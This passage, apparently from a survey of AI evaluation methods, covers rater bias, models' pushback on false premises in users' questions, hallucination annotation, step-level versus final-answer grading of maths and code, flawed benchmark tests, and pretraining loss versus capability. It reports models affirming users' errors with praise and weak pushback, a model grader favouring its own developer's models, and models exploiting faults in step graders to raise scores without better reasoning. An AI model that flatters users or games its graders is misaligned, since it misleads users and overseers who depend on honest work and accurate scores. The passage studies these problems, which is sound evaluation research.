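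In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues deliberately matched some prompts with responses to different prompts. Raters scored the misplaced response below the other response in its pair more than 97% of the time. They also marked misplaced responses as factually wrong more often, although moving a response to another prompt does not make its facts less true. Raters did not keep relevance and factual accuracy separate, even with a separate box for each.

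No study seems to have repeated the assertiveness experiment directly. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) changed the stated source of a comment instead of its tone and found that these labels biased people's judgments of fallacies more than models'. A study of how models correct their users is a closer test of wording.

### Errors planted in users' questions

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) put the error in the question. The researchers turned multiple-choice exam items into 2,685 false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and included them in requests to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For example, a student might ask for search terms about the "fact" that sunspots increase every hundred years, or a professor might ask for papers on it. The researchers also asked the models directly whether each statement was true.

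Gemini 3.5 Flash then marked phrases in the replies as explicit refutation ("is false"), indirect pushback ("is an oversimplification"), praise or confirmation. An invented example is the reply "That is an insightful observation, although most sources give about eleven years." With a single yes-or-no label, this would count as correcting the user, but the phrase marks show praise followed by indirect pushback, with no statement that the user was wrong.

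Models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to students and professors, but typically fewer than half of those replies contained an explicit refutation. In 29.4% of all replies to these two groups, the model both pushed back and affirmed the error. The replies averaged 46.7 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained pushback.

To find out whether readers noticed, the researchers asked 300 English, German and Chinese speakers to rate false statements from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate" before and after reading a reply. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation without praise or confirmation reliably changed people's minds. Even then, under half of the final ratings called the statement inaccurate:

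| Type of reply | English speakers | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |
| Indirect pushback only | 28.7% | 28.6% |

Among Chinese speakers, the only replies with a significant effect were those that affirmed the statement before pushing back indirectly. This may be a real difference between languages, but if participants were split evenly, each combination of language and reply type had only about 25 people. Models also wrote the replies, which could differ in more than their wording. Still, for English and German, labeling every correction a success would hide a difference that mattered to readers.

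People agreed much more on these phrases than they usually do on translation errors. Two English annotators reached an F1 of 0.77, and Gemini matched the human marks with an F1 of 0.70 to 0.77, depending on the language. Agreement between people was as high or higher in the other languages, but those annotators started from suggested labels. The task is easier than finding errors, because anyone can recognise "that is incorrect" without knowing the subject. The annotators left out statements that only an expert would recognise as contradicting the user. A reply that gives the right figure without any phrase that signals disagreement counts as no pushback.

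The marks can also help a developer test a fix. The researchers made each reply begin with "Wait a minute", which increased pushback and made it more explicit in some models. In some cases it also made models push back against true statements. The researchers would not have noticed this side effect if they had tested only false statements.

### Marked hallucinations in real answers

Another option is to let models make their own mistakes and have people mark them before anyone tests a detector. Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, did this for Mu-SHROOM, a competition covering 38 models and 14 languages. An organiser read a Wikipedia page, wrote a question that the page answered, and generated several answers. At least three annotators then marked the fewest characters that needed changing or deleting to make the chosen answer correct.

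Agreement among annotators ranged from 0.49 in English to 0.87 in Italian. This figure is the share of annotators who marked a character, averaged over all characters that at least one of them marked. English had more annotators per answer, which automatically lowers the figure, but this explains only part of the difference. One score measured how well a detector matched the characters that most annotators had marked. A second score compared the detector's confidence in marking each character with the share of annotators who had marked it, so doubtful spans did not have to count as simply right or wrong. On the hardest answers, the best of the 43 teams did no better than chance.

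Part of the disagreement is only about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, found that in 22% of the differing pairs of English annotations, one annotator's marks lay inside the other's, as "fox" lies inside "the lazy fox". They then scored each annotator against the rest as if that person were a detector:

| Rule for comparing marks | Against characters that most others marked | Against characters that anyone else marked |
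|---|---|---|
| Boundaries must match exactly (F1) | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Shared characters as a share of all marked characters | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Mark must lie inside a reference mark (F1) | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The same human marks score from 0.07 to 0.75 depending on the matching rule, so a detector's score means little unless the rule is given. The last rule, which Belikova and Rykov propose, does not penalize a mark for being too short, but this makes it easy to exploit. A detector that marks a single character inside every error gets a perfect score while covering 3% of the faulty text. They recommend reporting the rule's score together with a measure of overlap.

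Annotators still disagree when they label whole answers. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition in the same series, five annotators gave each output a yes-or-no label, and they often disagreed about what was a hallucination. *SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on scientific publications that went back to one label per text. Such labels are enough for filtering out bad answers.

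The Mu-SHROOM organisers chose answers that seemed to contain hallucinations, so the competition data cannot show how often models hallucinate. To estimate that, they separately checked a random sample of 100 answers in each of nine languages. The number of factual mistakes ranged from 46 in Basque to 97 in Arabic. Those figures are for open models from 2024 and earlier.

### Planted errors and natural ones

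A planted fault can prove that a scoring method misses something, but the experimenter chooses how often that fault appears and what it looks like. MontageLie does not measure how often models arrange true statements into a misleading story without being asked. Belikova and Rykov warn that artificial errors may carry traces of the method used to make them, so a detector can do well on them and fail on real ones. For translation, *Fact over Fiction* (2026) cites earlier work for the claim that artificial errors are fundamentally different from real hallucinations.

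*DetailVerifyBench* (2026) compared how well models locate planted and natural errors in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a token-level F1 of 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on natural ones. GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. *DetailVerifyBench* attributes the gap to planted errors being small changes to clean text, while natural errors are closely tied to how the model wrote the whole caption. Models ranked in much the same order on both kinds, so planted errors may be good enough for choosing a detector even when the scores greatly overstate how well it will work.

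Detectors trained on planted errors can also find natural ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on errors planted in peer reviews of scientific papers, then tested them on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 errors. The best detector caught all 20, although with so few errors its true detection rate could be as low as about 86%. It also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews.

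That false-alarm rate matters more when errors are rare. If the 20 errors were in 20 different reviews, the detector also flagged about 250 sound reviews, and only one alarm in 14 was right. If half of the reviews in a test set had planted errors, 82% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

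## Grading reasoning and code by steps or by final result

In mathematics and programming, a tester can often check only the final result, by comparing a number with a reference or running the code. The whole solution then gets one score. The tester can instead label each step as right or wrong, which is local scoring with the step as the unit.

The two methods can rank the same solutions in opposite orders. Here are two attempts at the equation 20 − 3*x* = 8, whose solution is *x* = 4:

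| | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 20 from both sides | −3*x* = 12 (wrong) | −3*x* = −12 (right) |
| Divide both sides by −3 | *x* = 4 (wrong) | *x* = 3 (wrong) |
| Final-answer check | 1 | 0 |
| Share of right steps | 0 | 0.5 |

In Attempt A, a minus sign is dropped twice, so 8 − 20 becomes 12 instead of −12, and 12 ÷ −3 becomes 4 instead of −4. The two errors cancel out, and the final answer is correct. The final-answer check therefore passes Attempt A, although every step is wrong, and fails the attempt whose only error is at the end.

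Step labels can be ambiguous when a valid step follows from a wrong line. If A had divided correctly, it would have reached *x* = −4 by such a step, and annotators could reasonably call that step right or wrong. Researchers usually avoid the problem by asking annotators to mark only the first wrong step.

### Training graders on steps or outcomes

Early studies compared the two methods as ways to train a grader, a model that scores solutions so that a program can pick the best. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had a 70-billion-parameter model write 96 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Either a majority vote or a grader then chose one. One kind of grader learned only from whether each solution's final answer was right. The other also learned from 1,560 solutions in which annotators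 had marked the first major mistake. For each method, people then checked every step of 200 solutions with right final answers.

| What the model learned from | What chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written-out solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
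| Written-out solutions | Outcome-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written-out solutions | Step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The model trained on final answers got nearly as many problems right as the one trained on written-out solutions, but more of its right answers contained a faulty step. A developer who counted only wrong final answers would have missed this difference and seen little reason to pay for written-out solutions. The step figures are noisy, though. The 12.4% figure falls to 2.1% if two raters must both see an error and rises to 22.8% if one is enough.

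The grader's training labels mattered less. Uesato and colleagues found that graders trained on outcome labels agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels, plausibly because a grader scoring an unfinished solution has no access to later mistakes and must rely on the steps so far.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on MATH, a collection of harder competition problems. OpenAI's labellers rated 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as right, wrong or neutral, stopping at the first wrong one. OpenAI then trained a version of GPT-4 on these labels to estimate the probability that each step is right. A solution's score is the product of those probabilities, just as the chance of an exact match is a product of per-token success rates.

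When step scores are multiplied, one bad step can give the whole solution a low score. Four steps at 0.98 and one at 0.20 give 0.18. Longer solutions also tend to score lower. Twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67, slightly less than the 0.69 for a five-step solution with four steps at 0.98 and a doubtful one at 0.75.

The step-trained grader picked a solution with the correct final answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics and science, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained grader and 61.3% for a majority vote. But the two graders had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also compared small graders trained on the same solutions.

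In that comparison, labels for each step worked best, whatever the amount of training data. The large step-trained grader supplied these labels, as well as single verdicts on whole solutions. Those verdicts made better training labels than final-answer checks because the grader rejected solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Step labels worked even better because they showed where the mistake was. Success still meant choosing a solution with the right final answer, so the results do not show how many of the chosen solutions were sound throughout.

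### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests the ability to find the first wrong step in a solution. The team collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, half of them with correct final answers. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step, using a reference solution. The team kept a solution only if three of up to five experts agreed, and discarded about 30%.

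A grader has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a grader that accepts everything scores 0. The table shows F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 for two trained step graders and two prompted general models.

| Problems | Right answers with a faulty step | Math-Shepherd | Grader trained on human step labels | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
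|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 3.5% | 47.9 | 68.2 | 79.2 | 93.2 |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 29.5 | 62.6 | 63.6 | 88.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 24.8 | 50.7 | 51.4 | 87.2 |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 51.8% | 23.8 | 44.3 | 53.5 | 82.4 |

On the hardest problems, a final-answer check would have passed 259 solutions with a faulty step. These rates are for open models from 2024, and newer models may reason more soundly. Still, the rise from 3.5% to 51.8% suggests that a correct final answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems.

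Math-Shepherd learned from step labels derived from outcomes. Each step's label depends on how often solutions that continue from it reach the right final answer, so an early error earns credit if later errors cancel it, as in attempt A. The grader trained on Lightman's human labels did much better on every collection.

Human labels aren't perfect either. Among the solutions the team kept, the first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the sound GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH ones.

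High scores on ProcessBench do not carry over to harder problems. *Hard2Verify* (2025) used leading models' solutions to recent, open-ended problems, and people spent over 500 hours labelling the steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a trained step grader, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

Developers would like to train such graders with less human work, and results from September 2026 are mixed. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a grader trained on step labels guessed by a program scored very low on ProcessBench, and the best result came from a grader with large-scale step supervision. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had a grader write out its reasoning and rewarded it only for correctly predicting whether the outcome was right, which also improved its step checking. These results are compatible,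 since wrong step labels teach a grader wrong judgements, while a grader rewarded only for predicting the outcome can work out which steps are sound.

A grader also becomes less trustworthy once other models are trained to score well with it. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that step graders have systematic faults, which a model can exploit to raise its score without reasoning any better.

### Grading full proofs

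Many problems require a proof and have no final number to check. One false claim can invalidate a proof even if everything after it follows logically, as *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out, and the proof may still look correct.

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four attempts per problem. Two experienced competitors graded each proof out of 7 points, with partial credit. Leading models of the time matched top human contestants on AIME, a qualifying contest that checks only final numbers. But on full proofs, the best model averaged 12.6 out of 42 points, and seven of the eleven scored 2.0 or less.

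The Olympiad is also harder than AIME, which explains part of the drop. But a final-answer check tends to miss some of the faults. Models assumed that patterns in small cases held in general, which may produce the right number without proving it. One problem asked for all positive integers *k* that make a certain expression an integer. The model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number does, but answered "2". Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single answer in a box.

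They also tried replacing the human graders with models, which received the grading scheme and a correct solution:

| Who wrote the proofs | Human graders | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

The graders o3-mini and Claude 3.7 often gave points for unjustified reasoning. Overall, o4-mini's marks were closest to the human marks, but it favoured proofs by models from OpenAI, its own developer.

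The low scores for writing proofs are now out of date. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad later in 2025. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at that year's contest, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. That Olympiad also requires full proofs, so the best systems can now score well when their reasoning is graded.

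Models also got better at grading proofs, but the proofs they accepted could still be wrong when correct proofs were rare. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that leading models judged over 90% of the proofs in one benchmark correctly. The researchers then had GPT-5 grade 48 attempts at two of the hardest problems from the 2025 USA Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven, so its accuracy was about 85% even though every proof it accepted was wrong.

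Giving the grader a reference solution did not fix the problem, and neither did taking a majority vote over five judgements. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) names accuracy and consistency as the two main qualities of a reliable proof grader, and repeating a judgement helps only with consistency.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean can replace the model or human grader. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) illustrates this style of proof with the formula A → (B → A), "if A, then B implies A". If we assume A and then B, A still holds by the first assumption, so B implies A, and the whole formula follows. Each line of the proof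 cites the rule or earlier line that justifies it.

If a proof starts from true premises and every step is valid, its theorem must be true, so grading the steps is enough to grade the whole proof. This method can now be used on famous problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The solution came with a formal proof.

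Checking each step of a formal proof cannot confirm that the theorem states what its author meant to prove. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 equals 0, so the statement that *a* − *b* is never negative is true there but false for ordinary integers. Someone still has to judge whether the formal theorem as a whole matches the original question.

Formal checking also gives no partial credit. Petrov and colleagues object that a minor error can make it reject an otherwise valid proof. It is therefore ideal for deciding whether a theorem is true, but less useful for telling a nearly finished proof from nonsense.

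### Wrong answer keys and bad tests

Most scientific problems have no formal proof to check, so testers compare final answers with an expert's solution. TheoPhysEval contains 50 unpublished calculations from current theoretical physics. Many of the answers are formulas, and the same formula can be written in many equivalent ways. To avoid relying on a model judge, Chandra and colleagues added specific values to such problems and asked for a number. One problem is to calculate the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a material, and they added two possible axion masses to it.

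GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of the 50 questions. The graders first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions matched Astra's answers. An automated review also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so the final answer key accepts more than one number for them.

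When a strong model disagrees with the answer key, the disagreement can expose an error in the key, but agreement doesn't prompt anyone to recheck it. If the expert who wrote the key and the model copy the same faulty formula from a paper, the model gets full marks. Chance matches and errors that cancel out should be rare, because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess.

The final score does not show why a model failed, either. GLM 5.3 solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without it. Chandra and colleagues read the solutions and found that much of the difference came from a sign error early in a set of linked problems, which spread to the later answers and so was counted as several failures. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that searching the web had confused the model.

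The usual way to check the result for code is to run tests, short programs that compare the new code's behaviour with what the test writer expects. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects, each with a description of a bug or a missing feature. The model changes the code without seeing the tests, and passes if the new code passes all of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries.

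They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned, so working code with a different name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three.
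- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if all the tasks outside the audit were sound. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so bad tests could account for most of the remaining failures. They could also make some passes misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the model recalled in its written reasoning from the project's published release notes, so passing depended on memory of the original change.

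OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives two estimates of how many of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken: 27.4% from a review assisted by AI agents and 34.1% from human engineers. Some tests were again too strict, but others were too weak. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that an incomplete solution could pass. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

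### Whether a maintainer would merge the code

Even perfect tests of behaviour would not show whether code is easy to read and change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates whether a maintainer, a person responsible for a project's code, would merge the change (accept it into the project). This requires judging the whole change, but no maintainer reads each model's submission. Instead, maintainers write criteria in advance, and programs and model judges apply them.

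Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of the criteria it meets, so good style cannot make up for broken code. Under HealthBench's rule, a response can make up for recommending a dangerous dose by earning enough minor points.

The criteria cover more than the behaviour of the finished program. One check runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes has not detected the bug. Another check limits which files the model may change. When valid solutions differ in small details such as function names, a language model adapts the tests to fit. This addresses the `get_annotation` problem but adds another possible source of error.

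One task is to write a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of its output would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, this warning would be split between two places. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored 0.

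Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Scores fell, and the gaps between models widened:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

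As with exact match, adding requirements lowers the score even if each is no harder than before. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each requirement meets all ten 60% of the time, but all fourteen only 49% of the time. The scores therefore cannot show how much of the drop comes from harder work and how much from having more ways to fail.

Cognition also checked the reference solutions more thoroughly. In 80% of the tasks, the reference now differs from the change the project originally accepted, often because reviewers found subtle faults in the original. One automated audit found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project. Maintainers had merged that code, so their real decisions are not a perfect standard either.

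FrontierCode 2.0 deliberately tests some requirements that the instructions leave out. For example, if a task describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, a thorough developer should fix both. In its audit, OpenAI had called similar extra requirements a fault in SWE-bench Verified. Cognition argues that a model can infer FrontierCode's requirements from the instructions and the surrounding code. Whether a hidden requirement is fair thus depends on what a competent developer would have noticed, and someone must make that judgement before tests can enforce it.

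## Prediction loss and capability in frontier models since 2022

A maintainer's criteria apply to a complete code change, whereas log-perplexity, or loss, scores individual token predictions and never requires the model to finish a task. Leading developers rarely published this figure until OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Outsiders can now compare the loss of these companies' models with what the models can do.

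### The published losses

OpenAI tested its base models on code from the company's own projects. These models have been pretrained to predict a very large body of text but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing major mathematical results.

These differences look small because they are averages per token. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%. Over 100 tokens the difference adds up to 23, so the better model gives the same passage a probability about *e*<sup>23</sup>, or 10 billion, times as high.

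The loss fell faster after February 2026. Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, one falling by 0.022 a year until that month and the other by 0.156 a year after it. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the first rate and about one year at the second. The fit leaves out an unreleased model from November 2026, whose loss was lower still.

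This acceleration is surprising, because developers normally expect the opposite. Scaling laws, which they fit to earlier training runs, relate loss to the computing power *C* used in training:

$$\text{loss}=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

*E* is the unpredictability of the text itself, and *A* and *α* are constants. Each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss above *E* by the same factor. If that factor is 0.8 and the loss above *E* starts at 0.40, three tenfold increases lower the loss by 0.08, then 0.064, then 0.051. Steady growth in computing power should therefore bring smaller and smaller gains. A faster fall would have to come from a jump in computing power, better training methods, better data or a measurement error.

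The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI admits its test set is small. Ord has also objected that the set contains only code, which recent models see more of in training, so loss on code may have fallen faster than loss on other text. *Paloma* avoided relying on one kind of text by measuring 546 domains of English and code separately. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, which is somewhat reassuring. But the tests did not include OpenAI's models, and losses on individual datasets did not always correlate as well.

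The steep part of the curve also depends on few releases. On thezvi's reading of the chart, GPT-5.2 in December 2025 had barely lower loss than GPT-4 almost three years earlier, and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 only about matched the older GPT-4.5. Most of the steep fall therefore happened in about seven months. With so few releases, METR's estimate is imprecise. In its best fit, the loss falls 7.1 times as fast as before, but the plausible range is about 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's figures.

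Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. As Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains, each company uses its own test data and its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. And the shapes differ. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as much steeper in 2026, but the figures it lists show a modest change:

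| Period | Change in Anthropic's loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 to April 2026 | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
| April to November 2026, with internal models | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 |

Even with the internal models included, the pace less than doubled. The list has no models between February 2025 and April 2026, so there could have been a sharper acceleration within that period that it doesn't show. Still, treating OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration as industry-wide requires explaining why its closest competitor accelerated so much less.

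### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Anthropic published its losses in a reply to Pachocki, who had proposed that developers use loss to compare models and agree on safety limits. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the losses of both companies' models with their scores on a capability index.

Anthropic's internal index is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the original combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks and estimates how hard each one is, so models can be compared on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic uses the same method but adds its own internal benchmarks, according to abstatisticalconsulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's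 Internal ECI*.

The losses and the scores on Anthropic's index in the table are Kaplan's figures. The last column gives Epoch AI's public scores, with 90% intervals, as a check independent of Anthropic.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 (124–131) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 (141–144) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 (145–149) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 (135–139) |
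| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134 (130–139) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 (140–143) |

GPT-4o and o3 predict almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 predicts clearly better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The public index ranks the four OpenAI models in the same order as Anthropic's, and its intervals for GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap, so neither Anthropic's private benchmarks nor ordinary noise can explain the reversal.

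Some models released further apart also have similar losses but different scores on the public index. GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5.2 scores 153, a gain of 27 points. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are 21 points apart.

Anthropic's newest models improved on both the loss and the index, but not in proportion. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011, but the index rose by almost the same amount, 4.8 points. The two measures can also rank models differently. An internal model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Opus 5.5 had a worse loss of 0.243 but scored 177.4.

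Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. A low loss is good evidence that a developer can make a capable model from that base. Later training may add a great deal of capability, so a higher loss is poor evidence that the finished model is weak.

METR noticed a similar mismatch in the speed of progress. OpenAI's loss has fallen several times faster since early 2026 than it did before, but the capability index has not accelerated nearly as much. The best index score had previously been rising by about 14 points a year, so a sevenfold acceleration would have raised that to nearly 100 points a year.

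Comparing speeds in this way assumes that an index point always represents the same amount of ability. But the size of a point depends on Epoch AI's statistical model, and a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. Equal drops in loss need not be equal improvements either, since the last few hundredths may be the hardest to achieve and the most useful. The ranking of GPT-4.5 and o3 does not depend on the size of a point, so it is stronger evidence than any comparison of growth rates.

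### What reinforcement learning changes

Part of the explanation is that developers measure a base model's loss before reinforcement learning begins, so the figure doesn't reflect later training. Two products built on the same base model therefore have the same recorded loss. DeepSeek, for example, built its reasoning model R1 from the same base as its chat model V3, but Epoch AI scores R1 at 140 and V3 at 133.

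In pretraining, a model learns to give more probability to the next token of existing text. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own attempts at a task, a checker such as a set of software tests scores each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. A model can get much better at such tasks without getting better at predicting other people's text.

Suppose the correct solution to a problem is 500 tokens long, and one early token commits the model to the right method. The base model chooses that token 5% of the time, and after reinforcement learning it does so 80% of the time. If it makes no other mistakes, it now solves the problem 16 times as often. Its log-perplexity on the correct solution, though, improves by only

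$$\frac{\ln 16}{500}\approx 0.0055$$

That is a fifth of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Even if developers measured loss again after reinforcement learning, a gain of this kind would barely change it.

Reinforcement learning has also taught models to reason at length before they answer, and to notice and correct their own mistakes. They can't do either when tested on how well they predict a fixed text.

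Better base models still help. According to Raschka, a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, and later training gives it access to that knowledge. Reinforcement learning also needs a base model that succeeds at the task at least occasionally.

Epoch AI's records fit the view that later training has driven much of the recent progress. The best score rose by 6 points a year among models that do not write out long reasoning, and by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds that progress accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived and leading developers turned to reinforcement learning.

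But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that reinforcement learning was one of three changes within a few months. Developers also began to spend more computing power on each answer, and models began to write reasoning tokens, so dates alone cannot separate these causes.

One of the four measures in that analysis, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If that is right, an index can rise quickly partly because its benchmarks resemble the tasks used to train the models, and the gap between GPT-4o and o3 may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

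### Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models

For closed models, outsiders have only the losses that companies choose to publish. Ivanov instead measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. All the test text was newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised it. Ivanov also adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers.

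Ivanov then fitted an equation that predicts a model's capability index from two things:

$$\text{index}=a+b\times\text{loss of the base model}+c\times\text{release date}$$

The value of *c* was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The equation therefore predicts that a model will score 6.9 points higher than one released a year earlier with an equally good base model. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period. The main result is that capability at a fixed loss rises 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (6.9 divided by 13.3), with an interval of 35% to 75%.

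By this estimate, loss accounts for about half of recent progress. Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress, provided the result also holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov calls "far from given".

The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores, but it could fit this well and still attribute too much to loss or to date, because both change as technology improves. The data include small recent models with poor losses as well as large ones with good losses, which helps separate the two effects. Simple changes to the method made little difference to the estimate. Restricting the data to one developer's models moved it more, but 52% stayed within the error bars.

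Release date is a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, including the amount of reinforcement learning, the quality of its tasks and the length of the models' reasoning. If developers faced a cap on loss, they would probably put more money and staff into these other methods, and progress at a fixed loss could then be faster than it was when they could also improve loss. Progress could also slow down if the other methods depend on better base models. We cannot tell which would happen from a correlation measured in a period without a cap.

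As a rough comparison, OpenAI's models gained about 10 points a year on the public index between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while their loss hardly changed. That is faster than Ivanov's 6.9 points a year, but it includes the one-time gain from the introduction of reasoning models, which came before all the models Ivanov studied.

### Making a loss look worse

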